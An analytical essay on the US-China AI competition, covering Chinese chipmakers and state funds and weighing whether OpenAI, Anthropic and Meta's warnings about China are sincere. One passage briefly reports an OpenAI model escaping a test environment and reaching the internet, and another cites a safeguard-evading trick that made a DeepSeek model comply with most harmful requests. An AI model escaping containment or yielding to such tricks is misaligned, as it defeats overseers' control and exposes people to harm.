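Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it in 2025, and Huawei sold about half of those, according to IDC figures in Brookings researcher Kyle Chan's testimony at the Select Committee's April hearing (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). By the fall of 2026, Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, said the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

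Washington was the first to protect Huawei's market, but by the time Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing was protecting it instead, according to ABC News. Subsidies that cut some data centers' electricity bills by up to half go only to those using Chinese chips. Cambricon, a smaller chipmaker, grew even faster than Huawei, with revenue in the first half of 2025 more than 40 times that of a year earlier.

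The American restrictions that gave Huawei this protection also cut it off from TSMC, which made its best phone chips, and its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. In June 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's chips were a generation behind. He may have meant it, or he may have hoped to discourage Washington from adding restrictions.

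SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, gains from export controls because they leave Chinese chip designers with few other manufacturers to use. Huxiu estimates that SMIC's most advanced production line can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while Chinese customers want at least 4.2 million. Huawei gets about 43% of China's limited advanced capacity. But the controls also raise SMIC's costs. It can't buy the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, so it has to use older machines in a slower process that ruins more chips.

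### The state chip funds

China's main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014, eight years before the Biden administration's chip controls. Each later round of funding was larger.

| Fund | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | About 139 billion yuan |
| Big Fund, second phase | 2019 | About 204 billion yuan |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan |
| National AI fund, partly financed by the Big Fund's third phase | 2025 | About 60 billion yuan |
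| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | $138 billion, a target that includes local and private money |

The three phases of the Big Fund total about 687 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion, about twice the $52 billion in the American CHIPS Act. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the Big Fund mostly buys shares, while the CHIPS Act mainly gives grants. If the fund invests 10 billion yuan in a company and accepts a return of 3% a year where a private investor would want 10%, the subsidy is worth about 700 million yuan a year rather than the full 10 billion.

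Chan thinks American policy "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The size of the Big Fund's third phase fits this, though the fund was already growing before the 2022 export controls. Chipmakers gain shareholders who are willing to wait for returns, and the people who choose the investments gain power over a whole industry. Some of them seem to have abused that power. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the fund's president and several managers connected with its investments.

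### The Hongxin chip factory in Wuhan

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) is an example of what can happen when officials care more about getting a chip factory than about checking who is building it. A little-known Beijing company and a district government in Wuhan founded it in November 2017, planning to invest 128 billion yuan and make chips almost as advanced as TSMC's.

The Beijing company owned 90% of HSMC and was supposed to contribute 1.8 billion yuan in capital, but it reportedly paid nothing. The district paid its full 200 million. Its stake made the project look official, and Wuhan added it to the city's list of major projects. In 2019 HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive, which also made the project look technically serious.

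That December, HSMC held a ceremony to welcome an advanced lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. The next month, it mortgaged the unused machine to a local bank for about 580 million yuan. The district had reported 15.3 billion yuan of investment by the end of 2019, but in July 2020 it warned that the project could stall for lack of money. The district took over HSMC that November, and in early 2021 the company told its remaining staff to leave. HSMC never produced a chip for sale, and Chiang called his time there a nightmare.

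The district could report a huge investment long before anyone had to make a working chip. Its partners could use public backing to attract suppliers and lenders without putting in their own money. The planning agency later criticized companies that had entered the chip industry without experience, technology or talent, and said it would hold accountable those responsible for major losses.

HSMC began before the main American restrictions on Huawei, so export controls can't explain its origin. The push for self-reliance was enough to get it started. That push has also produced real companies, including the memory-chip maker YMTC in the same city. Similar failures still happen in AI. Huxiu reports that work at a Guangzhou computing center stopped in early 2026 after Nongshang Environment, a company that started out in landscaping, ran short of money because shareholders had not paid in their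 capital.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In their prospectuses, both presented rivalry with the United States largely as a risk, warning investors about American export controls and limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

Zhipu gets more from the Chinese state. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that it helped China's military modernize. Within about two months, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had agreed to invest a total of 1.8 billion yuan, almost six times Zhipu's reported 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan. The blacklisting may have helped attract this money by making Zhipu look like a national champion, but DeepSeek had also just released R1, and cities wanted AI companies of their own. About 85% of Zhipu's 2024 revenue came from installing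 models on customers' own systems, which suits government bodies and state companies that want to keep their data in-house.

MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, largely from consumer apps. It could lose most of its sales if foreign governments came to see Chinese AI as a threat, so it has much less reason than Zhipu to promote the rivalry.

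### The military, the censors and the scientists

The Chinese military has made a similar argument for more money. In its 2019 white paper, the Defense Ministry warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap" with the world's leading militaries, and called for more investment in modernization. China doesn't publish how much of its military budget goes to AI, so outsiders can't tell how much funding the warning brought. AI made up a small part of the purchases in the procurement records that CSET studied.

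China's security services see AI as partly a political danger. Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT made Chinese leaders worry about both falling behind and losing control of ideas. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees online censorship, gained the power to vet generative AI before companies offer it to the public. But the worry about falling behind calls for looser rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2022 to early 2025 as a "Catch-Up Era" when Beijing loosened restrictions on technology companies to boost growth. Chinese companies can therefore benefit from a belief that China is behind, much as American companies benefit from a belief that China is about to overtake the United States.

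Ministries compete over AI as well. The 2017 plan put its implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology, which gave the ministry influence over research that other ministries and the national academies had led. Zeng cites a commentator who saw the whole plan as the ministry's attempt to assert its power.

Scientists gain grants and new institutes. Beijing's city government responded to the 2017 plan with its own program, which funds selected researchers (DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local*). Zhu Songchun left a professorship in Los Angeles to run a state-backed AI institute in Beijing. In 2023 he proposed that China treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) like "Two Bombs, One Satellite", its Cold War program to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. The American commission made much the same request a year later when it called for a Manhattan Project. Zhu doubts that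 ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and favors a different approach, which his institute pursues. He had a scientific reason to want a national program and would also have been well placed to benefit from one. The central government has not created anything on that scale for AGI.

### Who loses

Much of what helps Chinese chipmakers hurts Chinese AI developers. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the training repeatedly failed. Huawei has worked on this problem since, and The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes the company's goal as making Ascend chips able to run every AI model. Until Huawei succeeds, a developer that buys Chinese chips out of patriotism or under pressure may fall behind one that rents Nvidia chips abroad.

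The idle data centers don't solve this problem because many have weaker chips that don't work well with developers' software, while advanced chips are scarce (Liang, 2026, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*). "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," a Shanghai data-center executive said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Local taxpayers may lose too, since many of the centers belong to city investment companies that are already heavily in debt.

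Chinese researchers who want to work with Americans on safety lose contacts. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Chinese experts have set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that could represent China abroad. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), it faces both domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension.

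### American statements in the Chinese debate

Chinese officials and companies can cite American talk of an AI race as evidence that China should rely on its own technology. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chips, so that Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American technology. He was defending the sales to an American audience, but his remarks also gave Chinese opponents of the sales a strong argument. According to the Financial Times, some Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. The regulators had other reasons too, including a wish to build up Chinese chipmakers and a stated fear of hidden tracking features.

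American race talk may also help Chinese opponents of safety rules, as the participant at the Shanghai conference complained. But this is one person's account, reported secondhand by Transformer, and it doesn't show that Beijing would otherwise have adopted stricter rules. Some Chinese scholars discuss the dangers openly. Dong (2025) writes in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that the apparent international consensus on AI's risks "masks a profound paradox", because conference after conference identifies the same ones.

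Chinese writers who question their own government's motives are much harder to find. Huxiu's commentary harshly criticizes local officials, but it accepts Beijing's goal of self-reliance as a response to a foreign blockade. It describes renting banned chips abroad as something companies can do but not talk about. Reuters' sources on the data-center glut would not give their names because the subject was too sensitive. In Washington, by contrast, a researcher can compare lobbying reports, campaign donations and hostile testimony. Similar evidence from China is scarce, so it is easier to document waste by a county government than to find out whether a general, a minister or Xi himself exaggerates the American threat.

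## How to test whether corporate alarm is sincere

An American AI company's alarm about China is sincere if its leaders believe the danger is as great as they say, and strategic if they would sound the same alarm without believing it. Leaked memos, court records and decisions that cost the company money can all be evidence of its motives.

### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, which applies the idea to AI policy, also counts pledges that would do political, reputational or financial damage to a party that broke them. An act can separate believers from pretenders only if a pretender would lose more than they gained from it and a believer would still accept the loss.

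Suppose an AI company warns Washington about China. If officials trust the warning, they will adopt policies worth $200 million to the company. The company can show it is sincere by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned customers. An insincere company would give up at most $200 million in profit to be believed. A sincere one would pay another $150 million just to keep its technology out of Chinese hands, so it would give up as much as $350 million.

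| Profit the company would lose | Pretender | Believer | What observers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Stops selling | Stops selling | Nothing |
| $300 million | Keeps selling | Stops selling | Whether the company is a believer |
| $500 million | Keeps selling | Keeps selling | Nothing |

A sacrifice may not show that a company's alarm is sincere if it also brings the company a hidden benefit. If cutting off those customers also prevents $150 million of losses from copying, the net cost of the $300 million sacrifice is $150 million, and a company feigning alarm would make it too.

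Outsiders know these figures only roughly, so an act usually changes the odds that a company is sincere without proving it either way. If 30 of 50 believers and 10 of 50 pretenders stop selling, for example, a company that stops has a 75% chance of being a believer. One that keeps selling still has a 33% chance, because 20 of the 60 companies that keep selling are believers.

### Four tests and how they mislead

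The most useful test is whether a company has given something up to act on its stated belief. Outsiders often overestimate the sacrifice, because they see the lost sales but not the recruits, goodwill or protection from copying that the company gained in return. A rich company can also survive a loss that would ruin a sincere start-up.

Outsiders can also compare what a company tells different audiences. An executive who tells officials that China is about to win and tells investors that no competitor is close has probably misled someone. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people reasonably emphasize different things to different audiences, and a disciplined liar can tell everyone the same story.

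A third test is whether the message stays the same when the company's interests change. This works best when the facts stay the same, which they rarely do in AI. Someone who became more worried about China after DeepSeek released R1 may have been responding to new evidence. The test also shows little if a company's interests have always favored the same message.

Finally, if the alarm is sincere, executives' private statements should agree with their public ones. Private statements are less reliable than they seem, because executives also perform for colleagues and recruits, and lawyers teach them to be careful in writing. People who leak documents also usually choose the most damaging ones.

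### OpenAI from the "countries plan" to a slowdown

The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes two episodes from 2017 that are hard to reconcile. One is the "countries plan", which Landymore summarizes in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan to Pit World*. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country has to fund OpenAI because refusing becomes dangerous. Executives dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

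OpenAI calls this description "ridiculous". It says people only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between countries, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*. Clark now works for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to make OpenAI look bad. But Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, also described the plan, and the New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time.

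That same year, Altman began telling American intelligence officials about China's supposed "AGI Manhattan Project". When they asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." Kanchwala adds in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026) that Altman made similar claims in several meetings and promised evidence that never came. Officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. Neither Landymore nor Kanchwala reports a reply from Altman.

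Altman may have heard an inflated account of something real, since China published its national AI plan in July 2017. But that year he kept repeating an alarming claim he could not support, while OpenAI's leaders were reportedly considering China as a customer. Brockman proposed the countries plan, so it is only indirect evidence of what Altman believed. It is better evidence that OpenAI's leadership as a whole did not yet see Chinese AGI as a mortal danger.

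Altman also changed his emphasis to suit his audience. According to Kanchwala, he stressed national competition to officials, and caution and international coordination to people worried about safety. Marantz told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman constantly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, with China as the Nazis when the subject was national security and Google as the Nazis when it was business. Altman could have been sincerely worried about both.

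Sam Altman's public message has changed several times. In 2015 he said AI should transcend national considerations, according to The Intercept's *OPEN AI'S PITCH TO TRUMP*. In 2023 he asked Congress to license the most powerful models, and Biden officials told the New Yorker that he had urged them to regulate more heavily. By July 2024 he was writing that "democratic AI" had to prevail over "authoritarian AI" (Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat*). After Trump's election he said the president-elect would be very good at building AI infrastructure (Pringle 2024, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China in AI*). Four months later, OpenAI was asking for voluntary oversight.

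Some of Altman's statements don't fit the idea that he says whatever helps OpenAI. In August 2025 he said he was worried about China but doubted that chip controls would work, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating Chinas AI surge*. He was still criticizing the controls in October 2026. A company exaggerating the threat only to hurt its Chinese competitors would have supported the controls.

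Since September 2026 Altman has also argued for slower development, which Trump opposes. He told Axios that OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". That month OpenAI paused training after one of its models escaped a test environment and reached the internet, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Altman acknowledged that the new focus on safety would have a cost (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

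The pause is reasonable evidence that Altman fears losing control of AI, though OpenAI also needed to restore trust after its accidents. It shows much less about whether he feared China. In October he said OpenAI's best unreleased models were far stronger than any Chinese company's best, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI can slow down without immediately losing its lead. In March 2025, OpenAI had described the American lead as narrow. The change of message may reflect better models and new dangers, or a greater need to reassure the public.

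### Anthropic and the price of its China policy

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, even those operating outside China. Amodei later said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If he meant $300 million a year, that was about 6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was roughly $5 billion when it announced the policy.

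Anthropic probably lost much less profit than revenue, because it could sell the compute it saved to other customers. The policy also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude and gave Anthropic a favorable example to cite to policymakers in Washington. The policy still counts in Anthropic's favor, because OpenAI and Google did not announce similar ownership rules at the time and could take some of the customers Anthropic turned away.

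Anthropic's support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. In its May 2026 paper *2028*, Anthropic asks the government to tighten the controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI, all of which would help it sell Claude.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028: one in which Washington acts and American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and one in which it doesn't and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close contest would push companies to release models without proper safety work. It cites some checkable evidence for its concern about Chinese practices, such as a US government test of how models respond to plainly harmful requests. When the testers used a well-known trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model went along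 with 94% of the requests, while American models went along with only 8%.

A company interested only in frightening Washington might have left out other parts of the paper. The paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and it cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Anthropic needs that estimate to argue that the controls work. The paper also suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are "likely angling to influence US policymakers", and readers can reasonably ask whether Anthropic is doing the same.

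Amodei took more of a risk when he opposed Nvidia on chip sales to China. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China, which Nvidia badly wanted to do, with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic could risk angering an important investor and supplier partly because it also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

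In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators", but wrote that keeping bad people from ever benefiting was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". His private concern about authoritarian governments matched his public one, but he compromised when acting on it became too expensive. The memo concerned the Gulf, so it isn't direct evidence of his views on China.

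The Pentagon dispute cost Anthropic more. In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out (Fortune (2026)). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic won praise in Silicon Valley, but it could not have counted on that to make up for the lost business.

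The refusal mainly shows that Anthropic took its limits on military use seriously, but it is also relevant to the company's warnings about China. Defense officials objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, particularly during a technological race with China, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic would have had good reason to give in if it had been warning about China only to please Washington, and it could have accepted the military's terms if it had thought that beating China mattered more than anything else.

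The same dispute also allows a comparison of Altman's public statements with his private conduct. Marantz told WNYC that Altman publicly said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits while he was negotiating with the Pentagon for the same work. These positions are compatible if Altman wanted a contract with those limits, so the episode is weaker evidence of insincerity than it first appears.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and protect it from theft. We would expect a company that fears Chinese spies to improve its security. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Other things move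 share prices too, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. This may be a good way to improve the industry, but a company's sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity when it also attracts recruits.

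Some critics think Amodei's policies don't match his warnings. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that starting with transparency rules was far too slow if powerful AI was a year or two away. By November Amodei was proposing legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself, which answers part of that criticism. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with Beijing. Their disagreement is largely about how hard it is to make AI safe, and it doesn't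 show that either man is insincere.

### Meta's change of mind about China

Mark Zuckerberg spent years trying to bring Facebook to China. He studied Mandarin and went jogging in Tiananmen Square. In 2016 The New York Times reported that Facebook had developed a tool that could suppress posts in particular places. In April 2018 he warned the Senate about falling behind Chinese competitors. Three months later Facebook registered a subsidiary in Hangzhou, but the Chinese authorities quickly withdrew their approval.

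In October 2019, Zuckerberg warned an audience at Georgetown University about the spread of China's model of the internet. He said he had worked hard to bring Facebook's services to China, but "they never let us in". The American Edge Project incorporated around the same time, with Facebook's support.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a public policy director at Facebook until 2017, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools. She said it had also briefed them on AI and other technologies, starting in 2015, to help China outcompete American companies. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said Zuckerberg had been open about his interest in China and that it doesn't operate its services there.

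Wynn-Williams was promoting a critical memoir, but she testified under oath, and the 2016 reporting supports part of her account of censorship tools. Her description of the purpose of the AI briefings is harder to accept, because a company seeking permission to enter China would show off its technology whether or not it wanted to help Chinese competitors.

Meta's warnings have cost it little. Beijing had kept it out of the market, so it had few Chinese users to lose. It still earned about $18 billion from China in 2024, 11% of its revenue, mainly from businesses there advertising to people in other countries. Zuckerberg may have learned something about the Chinese government when it refused to let Meta in, and TikTok became a real Chinese competitor. But those events also gave Meta a commercial reason to warn about China, so its change of mind is weak evidence of conviction.

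### Comparing the three companies

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for its alarm about China | Unclear. Its 2026 pauses concerned safety | Partly. It gave up customers and defied Nvidia, but gains from chip controls | No clear example |
| Consistent between audiences | Poor in 2017, mixed later | Mostly, though its emphasis varies | Poor in 2018, when it warned the Senate while seeking entry to China |
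| Consistent as interests changed | Mixed. Its message on regulation changed, but its doubts about chip controls lasted | Yes on chip controls, though its interests mostly favored them | No. Its warnings grew after China kept it out |
| Private statements match public ones | Poor in 2017 if the press accounts are right, unclear since | Unclear. The leaked memo concerned Gulf states | Unclear. Meta disputes the main testimony |

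Anthropic has the best evidence of sincere concern about China, although many of its policies also serve its interests. The most damaging evidence about OpenAI's sincerity is nine years old.

Robert Wright, a writer who suspected OpenAI of opportunism, describes a quicker comparison in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* (2025). He gave ChatGPT the submissions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made for the AI Action Plan and asked it to rank the companies by how much they stressed beating China and by how much government help they wanted. ChatGPT ranked OpenAI first on both.

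With only three companies, the same one would top both lists a third of the time by chance. A sincere company that greatly feared China would also ask for a lot of help, so even a perfect match between the rankings would not show who was pretending. Wright thought Amodei's hostility to China was more ideological than Altman's. This agrees with the table, but it was his impression rather than a result of the test.

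### People who believe what pays

Many executives probably believe what they say, but partly because it serves their interests. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how interests can shape honest beliefs in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same file about a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with one person playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both could earn a bonus by correctly predicting the judge's award, yet the plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than the defendants did.

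When people learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to reach a settlement, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterward. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

When an AI executive reads about China, he already knows which conclusion would help his company. That knowledge could bias him toward sincere alarm, and his private emails would then match his speeches. The four tests can help catch a liar, but they are much worse at detecting this kind of bias.

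Companies can also hire people who already believe what is profitable to say. According to Marantz, Altman recruited frightened researchers by telling them he was as scared as they were. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. Giving up that money is evidence of Sutskever's belief, but it shows nothing about Altman's. A company can hire a policy chief who sincerely fears China, just as a donor can fund researchers who already share its views.

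Sincere people exaggerate too. Dean Acheson, secretary of state when the Truman administration argued for a huge military build-up in 1950, later admitted that officials had made their points "clearer than truth". He believed the Soviet threat was real and thought simplifying it would persuade people. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project might have been an exaggeration of this kind, or he might not have cared whether it was true.

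Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, makes a similar distinction between types of company. She thinks profit probably drives vendors that sell into geopolitical conflict and the investors behind them, but she finds a deep conviction in the early writings of Altman and Amodei that AI is a winner-take-all contest. Altman's best-known early warning, however, was about machine intelligence threatening human survival. He published it in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, so it is good evidence that he worried about AI before he could profit from it, though not that he worried about China.

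### Records that could settle particular cases

The best evidence on OpenAI's 2017 claim would be the intelligence officials' notes of their meetings with Altman, along with his messages from the weeks before. If someone he trusted had told him about a Chinese project, he may have been careless. If he had no source at all, he very likely made it up. The complete documents on the countries plan would show whether executives were really considering a sale to China or only discussing cooperation.

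Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already brought out records from that period. OpenAI published notes from a September 2017 call, saying Musk was misrepresenting them. Altman testified in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business, so the lawyers had little reason to ask about China. The argument over the notes also shows that researchers need whole documents, because each side picks the passages that help it.

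The forecast Anthropic made before cutting off Chinese-owned customers would make its sincerity easier to judge. The decision was strong evidence of sincerity if the finance team expected to lose several hundred million dollars and saw no way to sell the compute to anyone else, but weak evidence if the team expected other customers to replace most of the revenue. The forecast is better evidence than the figure Amodei gave later, because by then he knew that the sacrifice would make a good argument.

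In Meta's case, internal messages could show why it backed the American Edge Project and chose China as a theme. If employees worried privately about Chinese technology, that would suggest conviction, whereas messages about how well the theme polled would suggest strategy. Full records of the earlier briefings in China would help settle Meta's dispute with Wynn-Williams.

The most revealing document would be an AI company's internal forecast of Chinese progress. A board needs an honest estimate to decide how much to spend and what to charge. If a company told Congress that China might overtake it within months but told its directors that it expected to lead for years, it would have to explain the difference.

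## Whether self-interest discredits the claim of a race

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. OpenAI, Scale AI and a16z all gain from the race narrative, but that alone is not evidence about China, whose plans for AI don't depend on who makes money by warning about them.

A speaker's self-interest changes how much their claim counts as evidence. A warning is informative if the speaker would probably have kept quiet if there were no real danger. For example, an umbrella seller who predicts rain every morning is useless as a forecaster, even on days when it rains.

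### What an interested warning is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States and China are in a close race for AI, and then a company that sells AI to the Pentagon warns that they are. Suppose also that the company would be 95% likely to give this warning if the race were real and 90% likely if it were not, because the warning helps sales either way. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise the person's estimate only to about 51%.

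- A race and a warning: 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475
- No race and a warning: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45
- The chance of a race, given the warning: 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45) ≈ 51%

An analyst with nothing to sell might be 60% likely to warn of a race if there is one, since she could miss the signs, and 10% likely to warn of one if there isn't. Her warning raises the estimated probability of a race from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%.

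| Speaker | Would warn if the race is real | Would warn if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that profits from alarm | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Analyst with no stake | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The company's warning barely changes the estimate, but it doesn't push it below 50%. It would do that only if the company were more likely to warn when there is no race than when there is one. People who commit the genetic fallacy treat nearly worthless evidence as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

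The company's silence is much stronger evidence than its warning, because it passed up a chance to say something profitable. A statement against interest is stronger evidence for the same reason, since few people would make one unless they believed it. DeepSeek would benefit from claiming that its models match the best American ones. Yet when it released V4 Pro in April 2026, its own test results put the model level with American models that were already about two months old, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. We can therefore be fairly confident that V4 Pro was behind the best American models.

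Some statements only seem to go against the speaker's interest. The Huawei founder's modesty about his company's chips may be one example.

Warnings from ten interested speakers are little more evidence than a warning from one. If ten companies like the one above each decided independently whether to warn, ten warnings would raise the estimate from 50% to about 63%. But they share a motive and often share their sources, so anyone who has heard the first warning can predict most of the others. If the other nine only follow the first, the estimate stays at 51%, where it was after one warning. For example, Time and Transformer both repeated Alexandr Wang's faulty comparison of Chinese and American AI spending, so all three appearances of the claim came from the same mistake.

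Speakers with no stake in the claim can also copy each other. Two analysts who reached the same conclusion independently would raise the estimate to 97%, but if one took the conclusion from the other's report, it should stay at 86%.

These probabilities are invented, and a speaker's record is the best guide to the real ones. Sam Altman's later warnings, for example, deserve less weight because in 2017 he told an unsupported story about a Chinese AGI project.

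### How much sponsorship changes findings

*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, measured the effect of a sponsor's interest on medical research. It compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with other studies. The manufacturers' studies reported favorable results 27% more often and reached favorable conclusions 34% more often. They did no worse on the usual checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments.

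A bias of this size makes a study less informative but not worthless. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent studies reach favorable conclusions about 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favorable conclusion then means an 80% chance that the drug works. Now suppose sponsorship raises those rates to 90% and 44%, which makes favorable conclusions 34% more common overall. A favorable conclusion still means a 67% chance that the drug works. Some of the actual difference between sponsored and independent studies may not be bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed.

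A lobbyist's warning about China deserves more skepticism than a drug company's trial. A trial has a comparison group and usually a plan written in advance, and regulators can demand the data. An executive who says China is about to win doesn't have to say what would prove him wrong. We therefore can't use the 34% figure to decide how much to discount race claims.

The way sponsors get favorable results applies better to AI. A drug company can make its product look good without falsifying anything, for instance by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival drug. An AI developer can do the same by choosing which tests to report. V4 Pro looked roughly equal to the leading American models on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one of those tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, where V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's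 Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train their models on it, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

### Estimates that don't rely on the companies' word

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It estimated each model's ability from its answers to questions of varying difficulty, which put all the models on one scale. V4 Pro scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

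CAISI has interests of its own. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes it as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Its staff might prefer to find that America is ahead, or that the contest is close enough to justify a larger budget. The advance commitment and the reproduced result are better reasons to trust the estimate than CAISI's position in the government.

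Chinese developers have since narrowed the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June under its new name, Z.ai, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability more favorably, placing it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own programming test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

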